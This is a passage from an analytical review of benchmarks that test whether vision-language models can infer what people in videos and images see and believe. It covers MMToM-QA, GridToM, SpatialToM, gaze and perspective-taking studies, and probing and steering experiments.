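| 0.9 | 6.9 to 1 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| 0 | Even | 50% |

The odds fall fastest when the viewer is nearly certain that the person saw the glass, and a 5 per cent doubt roughly halves them. At $s = 0.5$, walking past the glass is weak evidence, and at $s = 0$ it is no evidence. The observation rule sets $s$ to 1 whenever the glass is out in the open in the same room.

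Other evidence can then reverse the answer. Suppose Emily's search of the cabinets makes a wine glass three times as likely as a cupcake. The fact that she left the glass on the table outweighs this only if the tabulated odds are better than 3 to 1, which requires $s$ above about 0.7. Two viewers who agree about everything except whether Emily saw the glass could therefore choose different answers.

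The relevant $s$ is the probability that a person who *wants* the glass would see it. The gorilla experiment suggests that such a person is more likely to see it than someone who is searching for something else. A viewer who asks only whether most people would have noticed the glass may therefore set $s$ too low.

### Two replies to the criticism

One reply is that MMToM-QA asks only which option is *more likely*. In the calculation, if the odds start even, leaving the glass favours the other option at any value of $s$ above zero. A viewer therefore doesn't need to be sure that Emily saw the glass, as long as nothing else points strongly towards the glass. The human results also suggest that reversals are rare, because the majority agreed with the answer key on every question they answered with both video and text. However, when the evidence is weak, a model that judges the options almost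 equally likely may choose the wrong one and lose as much credit as a model that has completely misunderstood the scene.

Jin and colleagues make the other reply, that the text supplies what the camera misses. A model needs to know where things are before it can work out what the person observed. The text can establish that a wine glass is on the kitchen table and that Emily went into the kitchen, but it doesn't state that she saw the glass. A model still has to infer this, which is easier if it assumes that people see whatever is in the room with them. The reply also doesn't apply to the condition that Li, Liu and colleagues criticise, which is video-only.

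The wording of MuMA-ToM's questions avoids some of the uncertainty. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that when Sarah moves David's book, it is unclear whether she knows he put it on the desk, but a viewer can choose the right option without deciding this.

### What a person's movements reveal

People's actions can also be evidence of what they saw. If someone looks round a corner and immediately turns back, a viewer who can't see round it can still guess that the person didn't find what they were hoping for. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested inferences like this in two experiments.

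In the first experiment, a student leaves his office to get lunch from a food truck. There are three trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building blocks his view of the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People infer that he wanted Mexican food most and had believed that the Mexican truck was in the far spot, although that truck never appears.

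Baker and colleagues built a model of these inferences, which later became the basis for BIP-ALM. For a single action, it calculates

$$\Pr(B,D,P,S \mid A) \propto \Pr(A \mid B_1,D)\,\Pr(B_1 \mid P,B_0)\,\Pr(P \mid S)\,\Pr(B_0,D,S)$$

$A$ is the action, $D$ is what the student wants, $P$ is what he perceives and $S$ is the situation. $B$ is what he believes, with $B_0$ before he perceives anything new and $B_1$ afterwards. The first term on the right is the probability that he takes this action, given his updated belief and what he wants. The second is the probability of that updated belief, given his earlier belief and what he perceived. The third is the probability that he perceives this in the situation, and the last describes what the viewer thought likely beforehand.

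The third term, $\Pr(P \mid S)$, is the model's observation rule. Like MMToM-QA's rule, it ignores which way the student is facing and assumes that he notices everything, but it does limit his view in each direction to the nearest obstacle, such as a building.

Sixteen people watched 73 short animations shown from above and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed was in the far spot. Their average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 is a perfect match. A version of the model in which the student always knew where the trucks were did worse on desires, at 0.72, and could not predict the belief ratings at all.

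The second experiment tested whether people could infer what someone had seen from the path that person took. Three food carts now stood in the north, west and east, and the 176 participants couldn't see which cart was where. They knew that the person liked cart A best, then B, then C. They also knew that A and B might be closed, that C was always open, and that the person would keep searching until finding the best open cart.

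In one example, the person first sees the north cart, goes far enough to see the west one, and then returns to the north. A viewer can work out the arrangement step by step:

1. The north cart can't be A. If A were there and open, the person would have gone straight to it, and if it were closed, they wouldn't have come back to it.
2. The person never checked the east. If A or an open B might have been there and was better than anything they had found, they would have looked.
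3. They must therefore have seen A in the west and found it closed.
4. The north cart must be B, because if it were C, the person would have gone to the east to see whether B was open.

This leaves C in the east. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and so did the model. Across 19 paths, participants' average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for a simple rule based only on the direction of movement. When a path had several possible explanations, both the participants and the model were less certain.

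These experiments are good evidence that people can use movement to infer what someone saw, but the participants had help. In the first experiment, the display marked the area that the student could see at each step, so participants didn't have to judge it from the images. In the second, participants had to infer what the person saw but already knew what the person wanted. The correlations measure how well the model predicts people's judgements, not whether a real person in that position would have noticed the carts.

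A viewer of the clip with Emily doesn't know for certain what she saw or what she wants. Leaving the glass could mean that she didn't want it or that she didn't see it, so it is evidence against both her wanting it and her having seen it. In the wine-glass calculation, if $s$ starts at 0.5 whatever the person wants and the two goals are equally likely, the probability that the person saw the glass falls from 50 to 34 per cent once they leave it. More of the video might help to show which explanation is right. If Emily stopped in front of the glass, looked at it and then walked on, it would be hard to argue that she hadn't seen it.

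### Measuring visibility and allowing uncertainty

SpatialToM uses VirtualHome, like MMToM-QA, but has a stricter observation rule. Yin and colleagues classify MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM as benchmarks based on symbolic locations and access rules. For SpatialToM, they use the simulated cameras, the distance to each surface and the outlines of objects to measure what each character can see, given where the character is facing and what blocks the view.

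In one SpatialToM question, a character searches cabinets for a towel while another character watches. The model must decide which cabinets the searcher thinks the watcher knows are empty. The searcher faces the watcher while inspecting cabinet 5 but faces away while inspecting cabinet 1, so the correct answer includes only cabinet 5. If both characters were in the same room throughout, a rule that ignored which way they faced would also include cabinet 1.

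Yin and colleagues also check that the video the model receives contains enough evidence for each answer, and they revise or remove questions that fail. Some questions have "uncertain" as the correct answer. In one, a character has seen a bottle on each of two desks. She misses someone picking up one of the bottles but sees that person put it down somewhere else. The question is where she thinks the bottle from the left-hand desk is now. She can't tell which bottle moved, so the correct answer is "uncertain".

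When "unsure" is an accepted answer, a model can wrongly give it to questions that have a definite answer. GPT-6 Astra answered "unsure" to all 20 questions about which of two objects a character was asking for, although ten of them had a definite answer. SpatialToM's rules also count everything visible to a character as observed, so its characters never overlook anything in plain view.

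## Does a grid world remove the uncertainty?

In GridToM, Li, Liu and colleagues made a character's perception depend only on whether a door is open. The characters are two coloured triangles that move around a 10-by-7 grid, seen from above, with a corridor and three rooms. A character in a room perceives everything outside it if the door is open, and nothing outside it if the door is closed.

The scene is also easy to make out. Each square of the grid is 42 pixels wide, and each room has its own colour.

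Li and colleagues drew 27 maps by hand. For each map, a program combined two sets of starting positions, two sets of starting directions and six orders of moving into the rooms, which makes 648 stories in all. Each story has a true-belief and a false-belief version, so there are 1,296 video-text pairs. The dataset also includes videos of what each character perceives, with everything beyond a closed door masked. In the main test, however, models receive the full view from above and must infer each character's view from it.

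### One story in two versions

In one story, a white triangle and a yellow triangle start in the corridor:

1. White goes into the red room and closes the door. Yellow sees this from the corridor.
2. Yellow goes into the green room. It leaves the door open in the true-belief version and closes it in the false-belief version.
3. White leaves the red room, goes into the purple room and closes the door.

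The question is which room Yellow believes White is in. The answer is purple in the true-belief version and red in the false-belief version. White corresponds to the marble in the Sally-Anne test.

Yellow goes into another room in both versions, so a model that assumes characters are mistaken whenever they leave will get the true-belief version wrong. This makes that version a better control than a story in which Sally stays and watches. But a model can still answer both versions correctly without attributing a belief to anyone. White always ends up in a new room, so the model can name the new room if Yellow's door is open and the old one if it is closed.

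The text states that Yellow can see everything happening outside the green room in the true-belief version and can't see anything there in the false-belief version. A model with the text therefore only has to infer Yellow's belief from what Yellow can see.

### What people and models scored

Li and colleagues tested models on 500 stories, and 12 people each answered questions on 100 samples. The table shows some results for first-order beliefs, which are beliefs about the world, such as where White is. The last column gives the paired score, which requires getting both versions of a story right.

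| Input | Who answered | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video and text | People | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| | GPT-4o | 6.2 | 100 | 6.2 |
| | Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | 16.8 | 100 | 16.8 |
| | Qwen2-VL-7B | 26.6 | 97.0 | 23.6 |
| | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 53.2 | 42.8 | 0.8 |
| Video only | People | 84.6 | 99.8 | 84.6 |
| | GPT-4o | 69.6 | 30.4 | 5.6 |
| | Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | 46.6 | 55.8 | 7.2 |
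| Text only | People | 98.0 | 98.1 | 96.6 |
| | GPT-4o | 14.2 | 100 | 14.2 |
| | Doubao-1.5-Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 84.4 | 100 | 84.4 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 100 | 0.0 |

Given both video and text, GPT-4o answered every false-belief question correctly. It would have appeared to match people on a benchmark with no true-belief questions. But it also named White's old room in nearly all of the true-belief stories, so its paired score was 6.2 per cent.

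Poor vision can't be the main reason, because GPT-4o did almost as badly with text alone. It got only 14.2 per cent of the true-belief questions right, even though the text included the fact that Yellow could see everything outside the room. Llama 3.3 named the old room every time.

Li and colleagues suspect that the models rely too much on patterns learned from false-belief tests. The story is very similar to the Sally-Anne test, where the usual answer is the old location. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4 tended to make the opposite mistake and treat the real state of the world as the person's belief. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are different models, but the contrast suggests that how a story is told can determine which mistake a model makes. The wording of the question may also contribute, because asking where Yellow believes White "should be" could suggest that White is somewhere else.

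Doubao-1.5-Pro's perfect score shows that a model can solve the task from the text. But the text states what Yellow saw, so the score isn't evidence that the model can work that out. The version of Doubao that takes images did much worse with the same text plus video frames, but it is a different model, so the frames may not have caused the lower score.

### Why people did worse with video alone

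Before the video-only test, the researchers told participants that closed doors block perception. People then got almost every false-belief question right, but only 84.6 per cent of the true-belief ones. Li and colleagues explain that being able to see everything through a doorway contradicted participants' physical intuition.

Someone at the back of a real room would see only a narrow strip of the corridor through the door, and might well miss a person going into another room. Participants who answered "red" for this reason were reasoning from ordinary line of sight, but their answer was wrong according to the answer key.

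### What the paired scores reveal

GPT-4o got 69.6 per cent of the true-belief questions right with video alone, far more than when it also had the text. Li and colleagues describe this as better performance, but the model's paired score fell slightly, from 6.2 to 5.6 per cent.

If GPT-4o always named one of the two rooms on offer, its scores also show how often it gave the same answer to both versions of a story:

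| GPT-4o's answers to the two versions | Video and text | Video only |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| White's new room both times | 0% | 64.0% |
| White's old room both times | 93.8% | 24.8% |
| Both wrong | 0% | 5.6% |

With video alone, GPT-4o gave the same answer to both versions of 89 per cent of the stories. When its answers differed, it was as likely to get both wrong as to get both right. Its higher true-belief score therefore came from naming the new room more often, whether or not Yellow's door was open. The other four models also had low paired scores with video alone, between 0.4 and 7.2 per cent. LLaVA-NeXT-Video gave the same answer to both versions of about 98 per cent of the stories.

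These numbers don't show why the models failed to account for the door. The models may have failed to detect it or to interpret it correctly. Li and colleagues explained the rule to people but do not mention giving it to the models in the video-only test.

They did ask the models simpler questions about which triangles were in the scene and which room each one had walked into. People got 99.9 per cent of these right, GPT-4o 75.9 per cent and LLaVA-NeXT-Video 37.4 per cent. So even in a grid world, with key frames selected for it, GPT-4o got about a quarter of these questions wrong. None of them was about the state of a door, which matters most for the belief questions.

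### Beliefs about beliefs

GridToM also tests second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what someone else believes. As White leaves the red room, it sees whether Yellow's door is open. If the door is open, White should conclude that Yellow knows about the move.

In one false-belief version, White sees that the door is closed, but Yellow opens it at that moment and sees White leaving. White doesn't notice and wrongly believes Yellow still thinks White is in the red room, so the correct answer is red.

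Given video and text, people had a paired score of 99.8 per cent on these questions and GPT-4o had 5.3 per cent. The best model, Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored 50.9 per cent with text alone.

The answers to the two true-belief examples in the paper appear to be reversed. In one, White sees that Yellow's door is open, so White should believe that Yellow knows it is in the purple room, but the printed answer is red. People scored 99.9 per cent on the true-belief questions, so the mistake is probably only in the printed examples.

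### Looking for beliefs inside a model

A model might contain information about a character's belief without using it in its answer. Li and colleagues therefore looked inside LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL. These models process their input in layers, each with many attention heads. An attention head gathers information from different parts of the input and produces a list of numbers called its activations.

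The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of each head. The model read a story and a statement such as "The white agent is now in the purple room", and the probe had to predict whether the statement matched Yellow's belief. It used this formula:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the head's activations, and $f(x)$ is the estimated probability that the statement is correct from Yellow's point of view. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ and the constant $b$ but leaves the model unchanged. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Many heads in the middle and later layers allowed much better predictions, while those in the first layers did not.

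Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the models represent different characters' perspectives. However, the examples they used to train the probes allow simpler explanations:

- **True-belief stories.** The probe had to distinguish correct statements about White's location from incorrect ones. Yellow's belief is true in these stories, so a head that only tracked where White really was would be enough.
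- **False-belief stories.** The probe had to distinguish Yellow's own view, with everything beyond the door masked, from the full view. The two inputs look different, so a head could respond to that difference.

The benchmark requires the model to start from the full view and work out what Yellow missed, but neither comparison does.

Probes also have a more general limit. A probe that extracts a fact from a model's activations shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. A suitable classifier could likewise extract the door's position from the video's pixels.

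### Steering the models

To test whether the information affects the answers, Li and colleagues changed the activations while the models were answering. They chose the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the activations of each one:

$$x' = x + \alpha\sigma\theta$$

The probe's weights $\theta$ give the direction of the shift, $\alpha$ sets its strength, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. This technique, called steering, requires no retraining.

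With video and text, steering raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video's true-belief score from 53.2 to 63.8 per cent, its false-belief score from 42.8 to 51.6 per cent and its paired score from 0.8 to 22.0 per cent. Shifting the activations towards the full view helped less than shifting them towards Yellow's view.

LLaVA's paired score of 22.0 per cent after steering is still below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. However, guessing would also get both versions wrong for 25 per cent of stories, while LLaVA did so for only 6.6 per cent, if its three scores come from the same run. When it gave different answers to the two versions, both were right about three-quarters of the time, compared with one-seventh before steering. This suggests that it had become more sensitive to what Yellow could see, although it still gave the same answer to both versions of 71 per cent of the stories.

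Qwen2-VL's scores can't all come from the same run, so the other scores may not either. After steering, Qwen2-VL reportedly got 60.4 per cent of true-belief questions and 97.4 per cent of false-belief questions right, but its paired score was 31.2 per cent. If the first two numbers are correct, the paired score must be at least 57.8 per cent. Li and colleagues may have reported each score at the steering strength that worked best for it.

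Even when steering changes a model's answers about beliefs, the steering direction may not be specific to beliefs. Sahin and colleagues calculated directions for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from three kinds of text: stories about beliefs, stories about photographs that may be out of date, and Python code. They then steered the model's answers to belief questions with each direction and measured the effect in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible answers. The direction from the photograph stories shifted the answers by 23.2 logits, the one from the belief stories by 20.9, and the one from code by 15.6.

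Steering may also change several things at once. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (2025), steering raised a language model's accuracy on 1,000 written belief scenarios from 32.5 to 46.7 per cent. Probes then detected more emotional and creative processing and less analytical processing. The paper concludes that emotional understanding is the basis of perspective-taking in language models, but the changes in processing accompanied the improvement and may not have caused it.

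### What the door rule settles

In their comparison of benchmarks, Li and colleagues list MMToM-QA as having no perceptual information. However, Jin and colleagues recorded the person's beliefs and included them in the training data, though not in the test. GridToM's advantage is that its rule is simple and its text states what each character can see. Adding a sentence such as "Emily can see the wine glass on the kitchen table" to MMToM-QA's text would have much the same effect.

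GridToM's rule is no more realistic than MMToM-QA's, because both ignore which way a character is facing. If the triangle Yellow points at the back wall of its room with the door open, it still perceives everything outside. Viewers who know this rule can work out what Yellow saw, but those who have only the video must guess whether the characters see as people do. About 15 per cent of the participants' true-belief answers were wrong.

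The grid is most useful for testing whether a model can infer a belief once it knows what a character saw. When GPT-4o is told that Yellow can see everything and still gives the wrong answer, the error doesn't come from ambiguous footage. The matched versions also suit experiments on a model's internal workings, and the review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) describes GridToM as a research platform as well as a test. But GridToM can't test whether a model can judge what a person in a kitchen would see or notice, because its characters have no limited field of view and never overlook anything.

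The published scores come from models released by early 2025, so current models may do much better. Liu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on GridToM, have since turned to the real footage in EgoToM, arguing that simulated settings such as grid worlds lack the perceptual richness of real ones.

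## Can models work out what someone else can see?

Several studies test whether a model can work out what someone sees, without asking about beliefs. Most use still images, so the model doesn't have to find the right moment in a long clip.

Most belief questions require only a level-1 judgement, which is whether a person can see an object. Some of the worst published results come from level-2 tests, which require judging how an object looks from where the person stands. A model can fail level-2 tests and still correctly judge whether the person can see the object.

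### Level 1: can they see it?

In *Beyond Recognition*, Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025) paired nine LEGO figures with nine objects. They made 144 scenes by varying where the object stood, whether the figure faced it and whether the camera was level with the scene or above it. Nothing blocks the figure's view, so a figure facing the object can see it. The correct answer is "yes" in half the scenes.

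GPT-4o got 87.5 per cent of these questions right. The other eight models scored between 38.9 and 59.0 per cent, about what guessing would give. Claude 3 Sonnet lost many points by answering that a toy can't see, despite the instruction to assume that the figure could.

The models also had trouble telling which way the figure was facing. GPT-4-Turbo nearly always answered "east" or "south". But when Góral and colleagues told the models the right direction, the models' answers about what the figure could see improved only slightly. The models could usually say where the object was in relation to the figure, so many of them seem to have had trouble combining the object's position with the direction the figure was facing.

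Prunty and colleagues showed models rooms from above, with a person and a number or letter on the floor. In early trials, models struggled to tell which way the person was facing, so the researchers added an arrow along the line of sight. With the arrow, OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, was right 98 or 99 per cent of the time about whether the person saw the symbol when the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer or the opposite way. At angles in between, it was right 81 to 83 per cent of the time. The angle shouldn't matter, because a viewer only has to follow the arrow.

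SpatialToM uses a stricter observation rule and tests newer models on a harder version of the task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six tasks, each with 63 to 100 questions.

| Task | Level | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the object that the character can see | 1 | 82.2 | 75.3 | 53.4 | 58.9 |
| Tell a hidden object from visible ones, or the reverse | 1 | 71.2 | 65.2 | 48.5 | 45.5 |
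| Pick the object that the character never sees in a series of moments | 1 | 63.5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 41.3 |
| Pick the character's view from similar ones | 2 | 65.0 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| Get left, right and direction correct from the character's position | 2 | 84.0 | 77.0 | 56.0 | 34.0 |
| Match a first-person view to the right moment | 2 | 81.0 | 77.0 | 60.0 | 42.0 |

Even Gemini 4 Argon, the best of the four, chose the wrong object nearly a fifth of the time on the first task. It did worse on the third, which is closest to what answering a belief question about a video requires. To know what Emily has seen in the kitchen, a viewer has to track what she sees at every moment, and missing one glimpse can make the answer wrong.

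The tasks have different answer options, so scores in different rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, level 2 doesn't look consistently harder than level 1 for these models.

Yin and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra a written record of where everything was and which way the characters' cameras pointed. On 20 questions from the first task, its score rose from 75 to 95 per cent, so most of its mistakes there probably came from misreading the images.

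Results on *VB* (Tripathi, 2026), a benchmark of real photographs, look more encouraging at first. *VB* mostly asks what is visible to the camera, such as whether a room number is readable, but seven of its 100 scenes are meant to test whether models can tell if one person knows what another can see. One sample question is "Does Bob know Alice cannot see the card?" GPT-4o got 20 of the 21 scored questions right, GPT-5 got 18, Gemini 3.1 Pro 17 and Claude Opus 4.5 14.

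These scores are weak evidence, partly because there are so few questions. The correct answer to two-thirds of them is "true", so a model that always said "true" would also get 14. One of the seven scenes also comes with a question about whether a man is looking at what a woman is pointing to, which doesn't require knowing what either of them knows about the other.

### Following someone's eyes

A person's head and eyes can point at different things. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) took 1,360 photographs of a man at a table, looking at one of two, three or four objects. In some photographs, he turned his head however he liked. In others, he kept his head pointed at one object and moved only his eyes to look at each of the others.

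The table shows the percentage of correct answers for photographs in which he moved his head freely. The human scores come from an earlier set of similar photographs.

| Objects on the table | People | GPT-5.2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94 | 64 | 50 |
| 3 | 88 | 46 | 33 |
| 4 | 76 | 31 | 25 |

GPT-5.2 did only a little better than guessing. When the man's head and eyes pointed at different objects and there were at least three to choose from, it picked the object his head faced more often than the one he was looking at. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it effectively ignored his eyes.

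That can't be the whole problem, because the models also did worse than people when the head and eyes pointed the same way. Sharper images didn't help GPT-5.2. However, the prompts told the models to answer without showing their reasoning, and GPT-5.2 replied with a single letter every time. It might have done better if it had reasoned about the picture first.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that training data contains too few pictures in which the head and eyes point in different directions. To test this, they trained GazeLLE, a specialised gaze model, on most of their photographs and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on such pictures in the test set rose from 15.7 to 34.2 per cent. This supports their explanation, but the test photographs came from the same shoots as the training ones, so the model may not have learned much about other faces.

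Judging gaze by the direction of the head hurts a model less in some benchmarks than in others. In VirtualHome videos, the eyes are too small to make out, so any viewer has to go by the head or body. But a film can show a sidelong glance in close-up, and a model that follows the head will then misjudge what the character saw.

### Level 2: how does it look to them?

In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 103 models, with between one and 90 billion parameters, on pictures of a toy monkey and an upright card. The camera faces the front of the card, which has a few characters printed on it, such as "81". The monkey sits behind the card and faces its back. The model has to say what the monkey sees on the card, and it has four options:

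- "18", the correct answer;
- "81", the camera's view;
- "78", which looks similar to the correct answer;
- "87", an unrelated option.

Each model gets each of the 28 cards 12 times, with the options in different orders. Of the 103 models, 91.3 per cent scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The average score was 9.0 per cent and the best was 33.9 per cent.

The models did worse than they would have by guessing. They repeated the camera's view in 75.9 per cent of all answers. Wang and colleagues describe this figure as a share of the errors, but their breakdown adds up to 100 per cent only if it is a share of all answers, including the correct ones. Camera-view answers therefore make up about 83 per cent of the errors.

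They then gave 24 of the models two simpler tasks with the same pictures:

| Task | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Recognise that the monkey's view differs from the camera's | 90.4 |
| Rotate the characters, without considering the monkey | 26.1 |
| Say what the monkey sees | 10.3 |

Judging by the first score, most of the models realise that others see things differently, though the last score alone wouldn't show this. But their 26.1 per cent on rotating the characters is barely better than guessing. Models that were better at rotation tended to do better on the full task (a correlation of 0.75), but those that were better at recognising that the views differed did not (0.01).

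A wrong answer about the monkey is therefore poor evidence that a model can't reason about minds, or that it would fail a typical belief question. The question about Nadia's keys, for example, doesn't require rotating anything.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models also struggle to combine the two skills. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 100 per cent on recognising that the views differ and 50.5 per cent on rotation. They reason that it should have scored about 50.5 per cent on the full task if it could combine the skills, but it scored 33.9 per cent. 22 of the 24 models fell short in this way.

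A simpler explanation for the shortfall is that the rotation task asks for a rotation outright, while the full task leaves the model to work out that it needs one from a picture that doesn't make this clear. Someone behind an opaque card would see its blank back. If the print showed through, they would see a mirror image, in which "d" looks like "b". The answer key instead rotates the characters 180 degrees, as if the card lay flat between the monkey and the camera, so its answer for "d" is "p". One model answered "p", the mirror image, for a "q" and was marked wrong because the key's answer was "b".

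This flaw makes the full task a doubtful measure of whether models can combine two skills. It doesn't explain why models repeated the camera's view, though, because that answer is wrong under either rule.

Prunty and colleagues avoid the problem by putting their symbols on the floor, where a person on the opposite side really would see a 6 as a 9. GPT-4o-mini named the symbol as the person saw it 82 per cent of the time when the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer, but 7 per cent of the time when the person faced roughly the opposite way.

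The reasoning models did best when the two views were nearly the same or nearly opposite. For o4-mini, accuracy was 45 per cent at the smallest angles between the views, about 30 per cent in the middle and 57 per cent at the largest. Prunty and colleagues suspect the models use a shortcut, such as turning every 6 into a 9 when the person faces the viewer, which doesn't work at other angles. The four-year-olds in Ding and colleagues' photographer task also did worst at 90 degrees.

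### Using what someone else can see

A model may correctly identify what someone can see and still not use that information. Psychologists test for the same failure in adults with the Director Task, in which a participant and a director sit on opposite sides of a grid of objects. Some slots have a back that blocks the director's view. If the director asks for "the small candle" and the smallest candle is in one of those slots, the participant should choose a candle that both can see, but adults sometimes reach for the one hidden from the director.

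Prunty and colleagues gave models a version of this task both as a picture and as text. For instructions with words such as "topmost" or "leftmost", o3's accuracy fell from 97 per cent to 37 per cent when a hidden object competed with the right one. The pattern was similar in both versions, so poor vision can't be the main reason for the errors.

These errors don't show whether o3 failed to work out what the director could see or worked it out but failed to use it. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests models on both. Each scene contains three or four numbered blocks and a partition that hides the largest one from the director, who says "move the largest block". The model has to say which block it will move.

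Five of six GPT models from the GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families chose the hidden block in at most 7 per cent of their replies when they were asked no other question. The researchers then added a question about which blocks the director could see. The models mostly answered it correctly, but they chose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often.

Guo and colleagues think that after a model answers the added question about the director's view, it interprets "Which number will you move?" as a question about its own view. When they asked which number the director *wants* moved, the rate at which the six models chose the hidden block fell by 12 to 76 points. They also tried telling the models that the director doesn't know about the hidden block and isn't referring to it. Fewer than 1 per cent of replies then reported the director's view correctly but still chose the hidden block.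 GPT-6 Astra had little room to improve, since it chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies with the added question alone.

When a model correctly reports what someone sees and then makes the wrong choice, the question about what the person sees may have caused the mistake. Such a question can also help. In another team's earlier version of the task, first asking what the director could see raised the average share of correct moves from 12.0 to 59.3 per cent. Guo and colleagues recommend running these tests with and without the extra question. The same precaution would make sense for benchmarks that ask what a character saw before asking what the character believes.

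### A two-stage test with video and sound

*Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (Zhou and Kong, 2026) tests perspective taking on first-person video with sound from the SAVVY dataset. One person, A, wears the camera, and the model has to say where another person, B, thinks A is, such as in front of B and to the left. Gemini was right 34.4 per cent of the time when it answered directly from the video and sound.

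Zhou and Kong then split the task between two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro watches the video and reports which part of B's head faces the camera: front-left, front-right, back-left or back-right. It was right 59.7 per cent of the time from video alone and 50.9 per cent with sound. DeepSeek-v4-Flash receives the report as text, along with details such as B's distance and nearby landmarks, and infers where B thinks A is. Overall accuracy rose to 50.7 per cent.

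The second stage depends on whether B can see A. If $\alpha$ is the angle between the direction B is facing and the direction from B to A, and $\Phi$ is the width of B's field of view, B can see A when

$$|\alpha| \le \frac{\Phi}{2}$$

With a field of view of 120 degrees, B can see A at 50 degrees to one side but not at 70. If A is in view, the model works out A's position from the geometry. If not, it is instructed to rely on sound and on how A has moved. The rule doesn't account for walls or whether B is paying attention.

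The two-stage method helped most when neither person could see the other, raising accuracy from 21.2 to 47.7 per cent. Adding sound improved accuracy in these cases by less than one percentage point, although Zhou and Kong call it a "crucial lifeline" there. The best overall score came without sound.

The improvement probably doesn't reflect better reasoning about beliefs. SAVVY's answer key is based on where people actually were, not on what B believed. If A crept silently behind B, B might be wrong about where A was, but the answer key would still give A's real position.

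The first stage alone also nearly answers the question. If the front-left of B's head faces A, then A is in front of B and to the left, unless one of them has moved since. But "front-left" is too coarse for the visibility rule because it covers every angle from 0 to 90 degrees. With a 120-degree field of view, B may or may not be able to see A.

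## How much of a low score comes from perception, and how much from reasoning about minds?

Suppose a model answers two-option questions about what people in a video believe. Let $p$ be the proportion of questions on which it works out correctly what the person perceived. Let $r$ be its accuracy on those questions and $g$ its accuracy on the rest. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,r + (1-p)\,g$$

If the model guesses whenever it has misread the scene, $g$ is 0.5. A model that usually misjudges what people saw but reasons well ($p = 0.4$, $r = 0.95$) scores 68 per cent. A model that reads most scenes correctly but reasons less well ($p = 0.9$, $r = 0.7$) also scores 68 per cent. The difference appears only when someone repairs one of the two steps:

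| Model | Score as tested | Score with perfect perception | Score with perfect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.4$, $r = 0.95$ | 68% | 95% | 70% |
| $p = 0.9$, $r = 0.7$ | 68% | 70% | 95% |

Misreading a scene can also push $g$ below chance. If a model wrongly concludes that Nadia saw Omar move her keys, and then reasons correctly, it will answer "the bowl" and be wrong. It could reach the right answer only by making a reasoning error. When a misreading always reverses the answer like this, $g = 1 - r$, and the good reasoner in the top row scores 41 per cent, which looks worse than guessing. In this case, swapping the values for perception and reasoning also leaves the score unchanged. A model with $p = 0.9$ and $r = 0.7$ scores 66 per cent, as does one with $p = 0.7$ and $r = 0.9$.

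Measuring perception separately helps, but the estimate of $r$ still depends on the value assumed for $g$. In Zhou and Kong's two-stage test, Gemini reported the direction of B's head correctly 59.7 per cent of the time, and the second model gave the right final answer 50.7 per cent of the time. If the second model never answered correctly after a wrong report ($g = 0$), $r$ was about 85 per cent, but if it did so a quarter of the time, $r$ was about 68 per cent. Giving the second model the correct head direction every time would measure $r$ directly, although in this test $r$ would mostly reflect reasoning about geometry.

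### Giving a model the right actions

Shi and colleagues tested whether giving GPT-4o the true actions would improve its score on MuMA-ToM. It scored 50.6 per cent when it worked from the frames and text, and 53.2 per cent when they gave it the true actions. People scored 93.5 per cent, so the true actions closed only about a sixteenth of the gap.

This is surprising, because models often get the actions wrong. Shi and colleagues compared the actions that LIMP extracted with the true ones, counting those with similar meanings as matches. Accuracy rose from 54.4 per cent to 86.6 per cent after LIMP used the context to fill in objects that the vision model had missed.

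More accurate information about the actions did little for a model that answered the questions directly. LIMP scored 55.3 per cent without inverse planning, close to GPT-4o's score with the true actions. Adding inverse planning raised LIMP's score to 76.6 per cent. These scores don't measure inverse planning with the uncorrected actions, so it is unclear how much of the 76.6 per cent depends on the correction.

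Li and colleagues found a similar result for real footage. Models given EgoToM's written narrations didn't have to recognise anything, but they still did much worse than people on questions about beliefs. The narrations only partly remove the problem of perception, though, because they mostly record what the camera wearer did, not what the wearer noticed.

### PDDL-Mind's state traces

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* reports a much larger gain from a different repair. Its system, PDDL-Mind, gives the model a state trace, which is a step-by-step record of where people and objects are and, in this case, of what each person has seen and heard. The name comes from the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal language for describing planning problems. The system works as follows:

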